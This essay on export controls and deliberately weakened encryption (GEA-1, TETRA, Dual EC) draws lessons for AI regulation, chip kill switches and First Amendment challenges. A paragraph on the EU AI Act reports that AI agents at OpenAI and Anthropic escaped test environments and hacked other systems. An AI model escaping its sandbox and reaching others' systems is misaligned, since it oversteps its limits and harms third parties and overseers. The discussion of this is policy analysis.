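These figures measure exposure, and nobody has shown that criminals or spies used the attacks on a large scale. The researchers who found DROWN had no reason to believe that anyone had used it before they announced it. The export rules were also only part of the cause. FREAK needed a browser bug, and operators should have switched off the 1995 protocol long before. But bugs are common in security software, and these were so serious because connections could fall back on weak encryption. Adrian (2016), in *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, concludes that the export rules weakened protocols so badly that they harmed people using modern encryption.

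### Ciphers weaker than they looked

Netscape's foreign customers could at least find out that their browser used 40-bit keys, but buyers of some European phones and radios could not discover the limit on their encryption because the designers had hidden it inside a secret cipher.

GEA-1, which encrypted mobile data on 2G networks from the late 1990s, fills three internal registers from a 64-bit key. In a well-made version, two of the registers together could start in 2⁶⁴ different states, but in GEA-1 they had only 2⁴⁰. An attacker can store all 2³² states of the third register in a table, then run through the 2⁴⁰ states of the pair and look for a match. This takes about one 16-millionth of the work of trying every key. According to *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2*, the attack needs 44.5 gigabytes of memory and only 65 bits of output for which the attacker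 already knows the original text.

Leurent (2022), one of the researchers, reports in *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* that the team generated a million random variants of the design, and even the weakest had 2⁵⁵ states. After the team published, ETSI, the European standards body that designed the cipher, confirmed to VICE that it had limited the cipher's strength to comply with export rules (*Bombshell report finds phone network encryption was deliberately weakened*).

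Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) reports that researchers found GEA-1 in current iPhones and Android phones, although phone makers should have removed it by 2013. The researchers thought it was no longer a serious threat, because most data had moved to newer networks and apps added their own encryption. Its successor, GEA-2, was hardly more secure, although they found no sign that anyone had weakened it on purpose. Secrecy alone can therefore let a poor cipher survive for decades.

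The other case, TETRA, matters more today. Police, armies and industry use this radio standard, also from ETSI, in more than 120 countries. One of its ciphers, TEA1, has an 80-bit key. Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels (2023), in *All cops are broadcasting*, extracted the secret design from a Motorola radio and found that TEA1 compresses the key to 32 bits before using it, which cuts the number of keys an attacker must try by a factor of about 280 trillion. Trying all the remaining keys took 52 seconds on an ordinary graphics card. The attacker only has to listen, and can also decrypt old recordings.

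Brian Murgatroyd, who chairs the ETSI group responsible for TETRA, told Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that a full-strength key would not have been exportable. He thought 32 bits had probably been enough 25 years earlier. That is hard to accept, because the computers Damien Doligez used in 1995 to break Netscape's export encryption tested 850,000 keys a second, fast enough to try every 32-bit key in under an hour and a half. The researchers made the same point by running their attack on a laptop from 1998, according to Crypto Museum, a website about the history of cipher equipment.

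Murgatroyd knew of no attacks on TETRA, though he accepted that an intelligence agency would not announce one. He also doubted that breaking the cipher would let anyone send false commands to a pipeline, because the attacker would need a fake base station as well, but the researchers disagreed.

Under TETRA's design, European police got a stronger cipher, TEA2, while railways, pipelines and power companies mostly got TEA1. Radio makers learned of TEA1's shortened key under confidentiality agreements. A customer who knew could have added a second layer of encryption, as British users did even with TEA2. Moving off TEA1 now means updating or replacing every radio on a network, and the old and new ciphers cannot run side by side securely during the change.

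### Access that changed hands

Other products had a hidden or built-in means of access that unintended users later exploited. Dual EC, a method of generating random numbers for encryption keys, became a US federal standard at the NSA's urging. *Juniper* (2015) describes it as an NSA effort to introduce a generator with a back door.

Dual EC uses two fixed points on an elliptic curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number *s* that changes at each step. It outputs most of the digits of *sQ* (*Q* added to itself *s* times) and uses *sP* to make the next secret number. Suppose the person who chose the points knows a number *d* for which *P* = *dQ*. Multiplying the output by *d* gives

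*d*(*sQ*) = *s*(*dQ*) = *sP*

so that person can work out the next secret number and every later output. The generator leaves out 16 bits of each output, but this adds only 65,536 possibilities to check. For anybody else, finding *d* is far too difficult. Supporters of such designs describe this kind of access as "nobody but us".

Juniper Networks, an American equipment maker, put Dual EC in its NetScreen firewalls, which customers used to send encrypted traffic between offices. Juniper told members of Congress that a customer it did not name had asked for Dual EC, according to SecurityWeek. Employees told Bloomberg that the Pentagon had tied some future contracts to Dual EC.

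Juniper intended to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden it from an eavesdropper. But *On the Juniper backdoor* (2015) describes a bug that could leak the raw output. In 2012 intruders entered Juniper's systems and replaced *Q* with a different point, leaving the encryption code alone. Anyone who knew the matching *d* could then record a customer's traffic and read it without breaking into the customer's network. Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues reconstructed this capability in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?*. Juniper announced the breach in December 2015. Bloomberg attributes it to APT 5, a group linked to the Chinese government, citing an internal document and two people involved in the investigation. Its report, reprinted in The Star as *Juniper breach mystery starts to clear with new details on hackers* (2021), lists telecommunications companies and US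 military agencies among those potentially exposed.

Intruders who could change Juniper's code could have planted some other flaw, and in 2014 they did add a second backdoor. But Dual EC made the first backdoor unusually easy to hide, because they only had to change a number that already looked random.

Intruders have also used wiretapping systems meant for the authorities. Many countries require telephone networks to support wiretaps, so manufacturers build the function into their switches. In 2004 intruders turned it on in Vodafone Greece's Athens network and listened to the calls of more than 100 people, including the prime minister. Vodafone had not bought the companion software that managed and recorded official wiretaps, so its staff noticed nothing unusual until some text messages failed to arrive in early 2005.

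A 1994 US law requires telephone companies to be able to carry out wiretaps. In 2024, hackers working for China, known as Salt Typhoon, reached some of the systems that companies use for this and copied information about court-ordered surveillance. They also stole call records and listened in on some people in government and politics. The law required companies to keep a particularly valuable target inside their networks, but it did not cause the whole breach, because the hackers had taken over much of those networks, often through old flaws in routers. That December, American officials advised people worried about the hackers to use end-to-end encrypted messaging, which the FBI had long complained about.

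### Distrust of sound products

Dual EC also damaged trust in the NSA's other work. In 2000 the government adopted a standard for digital signatures that included several elliptic curves from the agency. A published formula generated each curve's constants from a starting number, or seed, so the NSA couldn't choose the constants directly. But if the agency had known of a secret weakness in some curves, it could have tried different seeds until one produced a weak curve. It never explained where the seeds came from, and some cryptographers suspected a back door.

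An NSA employee had recalled that the seeds came from a joke phrase, but people searched for it without success. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* that one of its models had traced the seeds instead to an ordinary random number generator, started from a computer's clock. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result. Anyone making seeds this way would have had far fewer to search through for one that produced a weak curve, so a back door is much less plausible.

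For 26 years, people doubted curves that were probably sound, and some developers preferred other curves partly for that reason. A short note in 2000 explaining how the NSA had made the seeds might have prevented this.

### What carries over to AI

*You Cannot Ban Math, Software, or Physics* (guillermopower) treats the June order and encryption back doors as examples of the same mistake, and argues that regulated systems get weaker instead of safer. But "weaker" means something different in each case. A short encryption key lets an attacker read its owner's messages. Making a model unable to design a pathogen doesn't give anyone access to its user's files. The user loses a possible service, which another tool or an expert may be able to supply.

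When the filter on Anthropic's Fable blocks a request, an older model answers instead, which is a little like a browser falling back to export-grade encryption. But someone who set off the filter on purpose would only cause the user to get a less capable answer, whereas in FREAK, forcing the weaker encryption let the attacker read the whole connection.

A missing ability can still make people less safe in two ways. A model with weaker security skills may write software with more flaws, exposing whoever runs it. Moonshot's experience with Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that attacking and repairing programs draw on many of the same skills, so a regulator should test the security of a restricted model's code before requiring such a limit. Keeping a limit secret is also dangerous. If a hospital's security team doesn't know that its model misses certain flaws, it may take a clean report as proof that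 its systems are safe. Publishing the limit would prevent this mistake, which is similar to the one TEA1's customers made about their key.

The cases of Dual EC, Athens and Salt Typhoon apply much more directly to hidden access and remote control. Suppose a government required every exported AI chip to stop when it received a signed command. Anyone who stole the signing key could shut down many data centres at once, along with any hospitals and banks that relied on them. An intruder might also replace the key, as Juniper's intruders replaced *Q*, and take control from the government. Chips stay in use for years, and a hardware fault may be impossible to repair remotely.

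Some remote switches are useful to buyers. TETRA networks can permanently disable a stolen radio, and phone owners can erase a lost phone. In both cases the owner or the owner's network controls the switch and knows about it. The risk is greater when a foreign government controls it, especially if the buyer can't inspect or remove it.

China raised this objection on July 31, 2025, when its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20 chip, shortly after the United States had allowed sales of the chip to resume. The regulator pointed to American proposals for tracking exported chips and to claims that the technology for locating and disabling them was mature. Nvidia replied that its chips had no back doors. In a blog post that August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that chips should never have hidden controls or kill switches and cited Clipper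 as a warning.

Both sides had an interest in the dispute, since Nvidia wanted to sell in China and Beijing wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. Nobody published evidence that the H20 contained a hidden control, but China discouraged its companies from buying it. Like the makers of the elliptic-curve seeds, Nvidia had no simple way to prove that nothing was hidden.

A location check is less dangerous than a shut-off switch, because someone who steals a chip's key can fake the chip's location but cannot shut it off. If governments want to enforce limits through hardware, they could ask for this kind of reporting, publish the design and let buyers test it, though some foreign buyers would still distrust it.

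### What defenders lose

A ceiling on hacking ability would do more immediate harm, because the people who protect computers use the same skills as the people who attack them. On June 14, 2026, two days after the order on Fable and Mythos, a group led by Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, published a letter asking the government to lift the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories that evening, including Joe Levy, the chief executive of the security company Sophos, and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. Executives at Adobe and Zoom also signed, and the number of signatories later passed 100.

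The letter made three main claims:

- The order had taken the best models away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it".
- Other models could do what had alarmed officials, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi 2.7.
- China's open models were only months behind the best American ones, as Virginia Business also reports, so a pause was dangerous.

Edgard Capdevielle, chief executive of the security company Nozomi Networks, told SC Media that policy binds defenders but not attackers (*100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). Fortune (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who signed the appeal, saw a parallel with the encryption controls of the 1990s.

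The signatories know the work, though some of them sell security products and had a commercial interest in the tools. Their first two claims are in some tension, because if GPT-5.5 could do everything that had worried officials, defenders could have switched to it and lost little. The letter's case is stronger if the withdrawn models were better at other defensive work. Stamos told Axios that Fable could not simply search the entire Linux kernel for security flaws, and that only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a complete automated attack. By his account, the most important loss was Mythos, which approved American organisations got back after two weeks.

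There is good evidence that AI can find serious software flaws. In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found an exploitable flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before it reached an official release. Cody credits Anthropic's project with finding more than 10,000 serious flaws, which suggests how far the technology has come since. guillermopower's essay also repeats a claim, which it attributes to the NSA's director, that Mythos found flaws in nearly all of the agency's classified systems within hours. Senator Mark Warner used the same example to argue for export controls. His conclusion and guillermopower's are both reasonable, since a tool that good would help the NSA repair its systems and help a rival break into them.

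Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone repairs it. In May, members of the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) warned the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, that AI could find and exploit flaws faster than existing institutions could handle. They asked him to plan for a large number of reports from AI. Lambert describes a wave of critical flaws in October that strained response teams, which suggests the members were right to worry, though he thought the system had coped.

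This weakens the argument that every pause in access leaves defenders much worse off. If the people who repair software already have more reports than they can handle, an eighteen-day delay in finding more flaws may matter little. Hiring people to help the volunteers who maintain free software could do more good than a better model. But defenders also use AI to write and test repairs, and a permanent ceiling on hacking ability would probably make AI worse at both, slowing repair work that is already behind.

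Giving the strongest models only to vetted defenders avoids much of this loss. The models keep their full ability, and defenders get the kind of head start Anthropic gave them with Mythos Preview. The House letter asked for wider "controlled defensive access" a month before the June order. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and more than 100 other organisations called on AI companies to give their best models to hospitals and infrastructure operators, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). They also wanted governments to help fund and coordinate the defence.

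The difficulty is deciding who counts as a defender. A large bank can pass a background check more easily than an unpaid programmer in another country who maintains software the bank depends on. When officials sorted TETRA users by category, railways and power companies, whose failure could endanger many people, mostly ended up with the weakest cipher. AI companies could avoid this by admitting people according to the systems they look after, and by telling everyone else which abilities their version lacks.

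## What courts and constitutions allow

An American court would probably uphold a limit on the computing power used to train a model, or on what a commercial AI service can do. It would be much more suspicious of a ban on publishing research. Both predictions are uncertain, because neither the 1990s lawsuits over encryption exports nor the first lawsuit against the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models produced a final ruling on the Constitution.

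### Three lawsuits over encryption code

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids laws that abridge freedom of speech. Judges are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", which blocks speech before it is published instead of punishing it afterwards. If computer code is speech, a rule requiring a licence to export it looks like a prior restraint.

Philip Karn, an engineer, sued after the State Department allowed exports of the book *Applied Cryptography* but not of a disk containing the same code. In *Karn v. US Dept. of State* (1996), Judge Charles Richey of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia assumed that the code was speech but still ruled for the government. Officials wanted to control the disk because foreigners could use it to encrypt messages, not because of the ideas the code expressed. Richey therefore called the rule "content-neutral", so it only had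 to serve an important government interest without restricting much more speech than necessary.

Karn objected that people abroad could already get the code. Richey refused to consider this objection because he would have had to second-guess the president on foreign policy. According to the Belfer Center, a Harvard research institute, an appeals court later sent the case back. No higher court decided it.

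Daniel Bernstein wrote his program, Snuffle, as a graduate student, partly to show that the export rules were absurd. The rules covered encryption but not hash functions, which turn an input of any length into a short number. Snuffle could turn a hash function into an encryption program. Its source code, which was under four pages long, left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself. The State Department still told Bernstein that he needed a licence to publish the code, a description of it in English, and his academic paper. After he sued, it dropped the requirement for the paper.

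Daniel Bernstein won *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) in the Ninth Circuit by two votes to one. The majority compared cryptographers' use of source code to mathematicians' use of equations. It objected that officials could refuse a licence on vague grounds of national security or foreign policy, that they could delay indefinitely by referring an application to the president, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. The dissenting judge replied that most people who want encryption code want it to encrypt things, and that few people can read it.

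The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not hold that all software is speech, and it expressed no opinion on object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to put encryption programs on his course website. Officials let him export a printed textbook chapter containing such code but said that an electronic copy might need a licence. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that courts should consider what the code does when deciding whether a restriction is justified, and that the government must show the harm is "real, not merely conjectural". The export rules had just changed, so the Sixth Circuit sent the case back to the lower court without applying this test itself.

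### How much the lawsuits changed

Bernstein's victory had little direct effect. The lower court had suspended its order against the government during the appeal, and the appeal ruling lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the Ninth Circuit withdrew that ruling in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999) so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case. The government issued new export rules before the rehearing could take place, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003.

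FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999) predicted that the May ruling, if it survived, would force the government to reconsider its whole approach. Vice President Gore announced looser rules four months later, but by then the administration also faced pressure from Congress and the computer industry. The lawsuits probably most influenced the rules' lighter treatment of freely published source code, which removed most of what Bernstein and Junger had complained about. The Junger ruling came almost three months after those rules, so it cannot have caused the change.

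### Which parts of AI count as speech

Published research has the strongest claim to protection. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that a law making AI research secret would be a classic prior restraint. The government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", a standard from the 1971 case in which it failed to stop newspapers printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

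In 1979 a judge stopped a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after another newspaper published similar material. A paper on more efficient AI training would be harder to suppress, because somebody else would have to spend months using the method before it did any harm. Scher also helped write the proposed treaty that would ban such research. The treaty would face this obstacle in the United States, since a treaty cannot override the Constitution.

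The source code for training a model is also text that engineers read and discuss, so Bernstein's argument covers it fairly well. But a limit on running that code, such as a cap on training compute, looks more like a building permit. The Ninth Circuit contrasted encryption licences with building permits, which carry little danger of censorship even though an official could misuse one to stop a newspaper building a printing plant. AI companies could cite a 1983 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a state tax on ink and paper that fell on a few large newspapers, but that tax singled out the press, whereas a compute limit would apply to weather models as well as chatbots.

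Model weights are the hardest case. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably does not protect weights, because weights instruct a machine and nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. They cite the Ninth Circuit as having refused to protect object code, but the court left that question open.

The EFF, which supported the 1990s challenges, argues that code is still speech and that free expression requires access to tools such as language models. A narrower argument for protecting weights is that researchers publish them so that others can study how a model works. The Ninth Circuit based its decision in Bernstein's case on how people in the field used source code, after he filed statements from many experts and the government offered no evidence in reply. A university that released weights with a paper could make a similar case, but a judge who followed the Junger ruling would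 still consider what the weights let people do.

A hosted model's answers are easier to recognise as speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat them as the user's speech, amplified by the model, rather than the model's own. Readers also have rights, and in 1965 the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda by post. But breaking into a bank's computers is not protected speech just because an AI agent does it by typing commands.

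### Limiting a product or banning a publication

Whether a limit survives in court would depend heavily on what it targets. A court could treat a compute cap or a ban on models that can break into computers as content-neutral, as the court in Karn's case treated the disk rule. A rule that a model must not explain how to make a pathogen concerns the subject of the model's answers, so a court might apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling government interest and a rule written narrowly to serve it.

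The government can win even under strict scrutiny. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a law that stopped a human rights group from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist organisations, without requiring the government to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher think this precedent would help a rule against AI assistance with biological weapons. They are less confident about rules meant to prevent loss of control of AI, a risk some judges might find too speculative.

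Requiring a company to limit its product also restricts less speech than banning publication. A company that must prevent its hosted model from designing a pathogen can still publish its training methods and campaign against the law. Richey similarly noted that Karn could spread information about cryptography in other ways. Courts have since often upheld rules aimed at what software does. In 2001 a federal appeals court accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against a website that had posted DeCSS, a program for decrypting DVDs.

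The file a developer publishes when it releases an open-weight model is also the product, so a ceiling on hosted models would be easier to defend in court than one on open-weight models.

If a court treated a licensing law as a restraint on speech, the law would need safeguards against censorship. Mark and Scher list clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a requirement that the government justify any refusal. The framework for reviewing models is secret, so the public cannot check whether it includes any of these. Congress could write them into a licensing law such as the MONITOR Act.

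### Was using Fable an export?

The June order raised the more basic question of whether Congress had given the Commerce Department this power. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a Commerce regulation that lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither obviously supports an order covering a Canadian engineer.

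It is also unclear whether anyone exported anything. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the rules treat the release of technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who uses Fable sends a question and gets an answer, without seeing the source code or weights. The Commerce Department had said in 2016 that theoretical or potential access to a technology does not count as a release. In three opinions issued between 2009 and 2014, it had also concluded that using software over the internet is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying code or technology.

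Commerce could answer that a foreign company can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that a skilled programmer can reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exempt object code. That is a good argument about the existing rules, though distillation may be a much more practical way to copy a product than reconstructing source code. The Remote Access Security Act, still pending in June, suggests that some lawmakers thought Commerce lacked power over online access. The November rule on renting chips largely avoids the problem because it requires a licence for the physical chips.

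Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, found the government's legal authority plausible. He has also suggested treating individual answers as controlled technology. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* provides some evidence for this approach. The Law Reform Institute asked models from four American developers for weapons-related information, without trying to get around their safeguards. Every model produced something that an expert thought the arms export rules probably covered, though nobody built the items to check the answers.

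Controlling individual answers would fit the law better than controlling access to a whole model, but it would be hard. An expert may need hours to classify one piece of technical information, and the result can depend on the recipient's nationality. A company could be liable under civil law even if the user tricked its model.

Courts usually defer to the government on exports. Congress has exempted export controls from the law that companies ordinarily use to challenge agency decisions, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials violated the Constitution or clearly exceeded their powers. Judges are more willing to decide what a word such as "export" means than whether a product threatens national security.

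Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, made both kinds of argument when it sued on June 23. It dropped the case after the models became available again, according to a notice from its law firm, Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). As with encryption, the government had relaxed its rule before a court could decide whether it was lawful.

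### Crimes with uncertain edges

A criminal law is void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it lets police and prosecutors enforce it arbitrarily. The Sanders and Casar bill is open to challenge on these grounds because it would criminalize developing systems with abilities that "could lead to" superintelligence.

In 2015 the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes involving "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. Prosecutors could argue that a case under the AI bill would concern a real system, which they could test. But a jury would still have to guess what the system might lead to, and experts disagree about that.

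Courts tolerate more vagueness when a law regulates businesses, which can ask officials for guidance before they act, and when the penalties are civil. The SAFE AI Act's civil penalties would therefore be easier to defend. A company that had plainly built a forbidden system could not defend itself by arguing that the law is unclear in harder cases. Richey rejected Karn's complaint about vague export rules partly because officials had not applied those rules to Karn's disk.

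Congress could reduce the risk of a court finding the law too vague by having a regulator publish tests and thresholds, and by punishing only people who knew their system exceeded the thresholds. A limit of 10²⁵ operations is not vague, though it may have other faults.

### The European Commission's powers

European law gives regulators clearer authority. Since August 2, 2026, the AI Act has let the European Commission demand information about general-purpose models, test them, and restrict or withdraw them from the market. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

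Companies can challenge these decisions in the EU's courts, which can cancel or change a fine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects expression, scientific research and the freedom to run a business, but it allows proportionate limits on all three. A European judge would probably focus more on whether a milder measure would have worked than on whether model weights are speech.

The European Commission's powers may not cover everything that happens inside a laboratory. Bloomberg reported on December 4, 2026 that the Commission planned to open a formal investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the law's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

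Their argument has a basis in the AI Act, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test became real-world testing when the agents reached another company's computers. The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks from development as well as from sale and use. If the exclusion applies anyway, the Commission would have little power over a dangerous model that a company never released.

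### Restraint by request

Governments can also ask researchers to hold back, which avoids most of these legal problems. Mark and Scher describe how, before the United States entered the Second World War, Leo Szilard and other physicists chose on their own to withhold results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these results was that graphite worked well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made a mistake in their own measurements, rejected graphite and spent the war trying to get enough heavy water instead.

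The NSA tried something similar with cryptography around 1980, when university researchers began to publish work it had expected to keep secret. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors send papers to the agency before publication. The agency could ask for changes but not insist on them.

Voluntary secrecy depended on the cooperation of everyone who saw a paper. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of its researchers. Xerox agreed, but a copy reached John Gilmore, later a founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, who posted it on the internet.

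In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Both companies had found mathematical weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) announced no pause, but the companies withheld their methods and restricted access to the findings.

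When the government only asks a company to do something, the company has no order to challenge in court. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into suppressing speech. Persuasion can be hard to distinguish from coercion when the government has recently shut off one of those companies' best products.

Two companies can keep a secret more easily than the many academics who worked on cryptography in the 1980s, but they cannot stop others from making the same discovery. For this reason, the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for careful disclosure and against slowing the research. A delay would still help if people used the time to replace the vulnerable encryption. The companies say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US standards designed to resist quantum computers, and both plan to switch to those standards in the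 first half of 2027.
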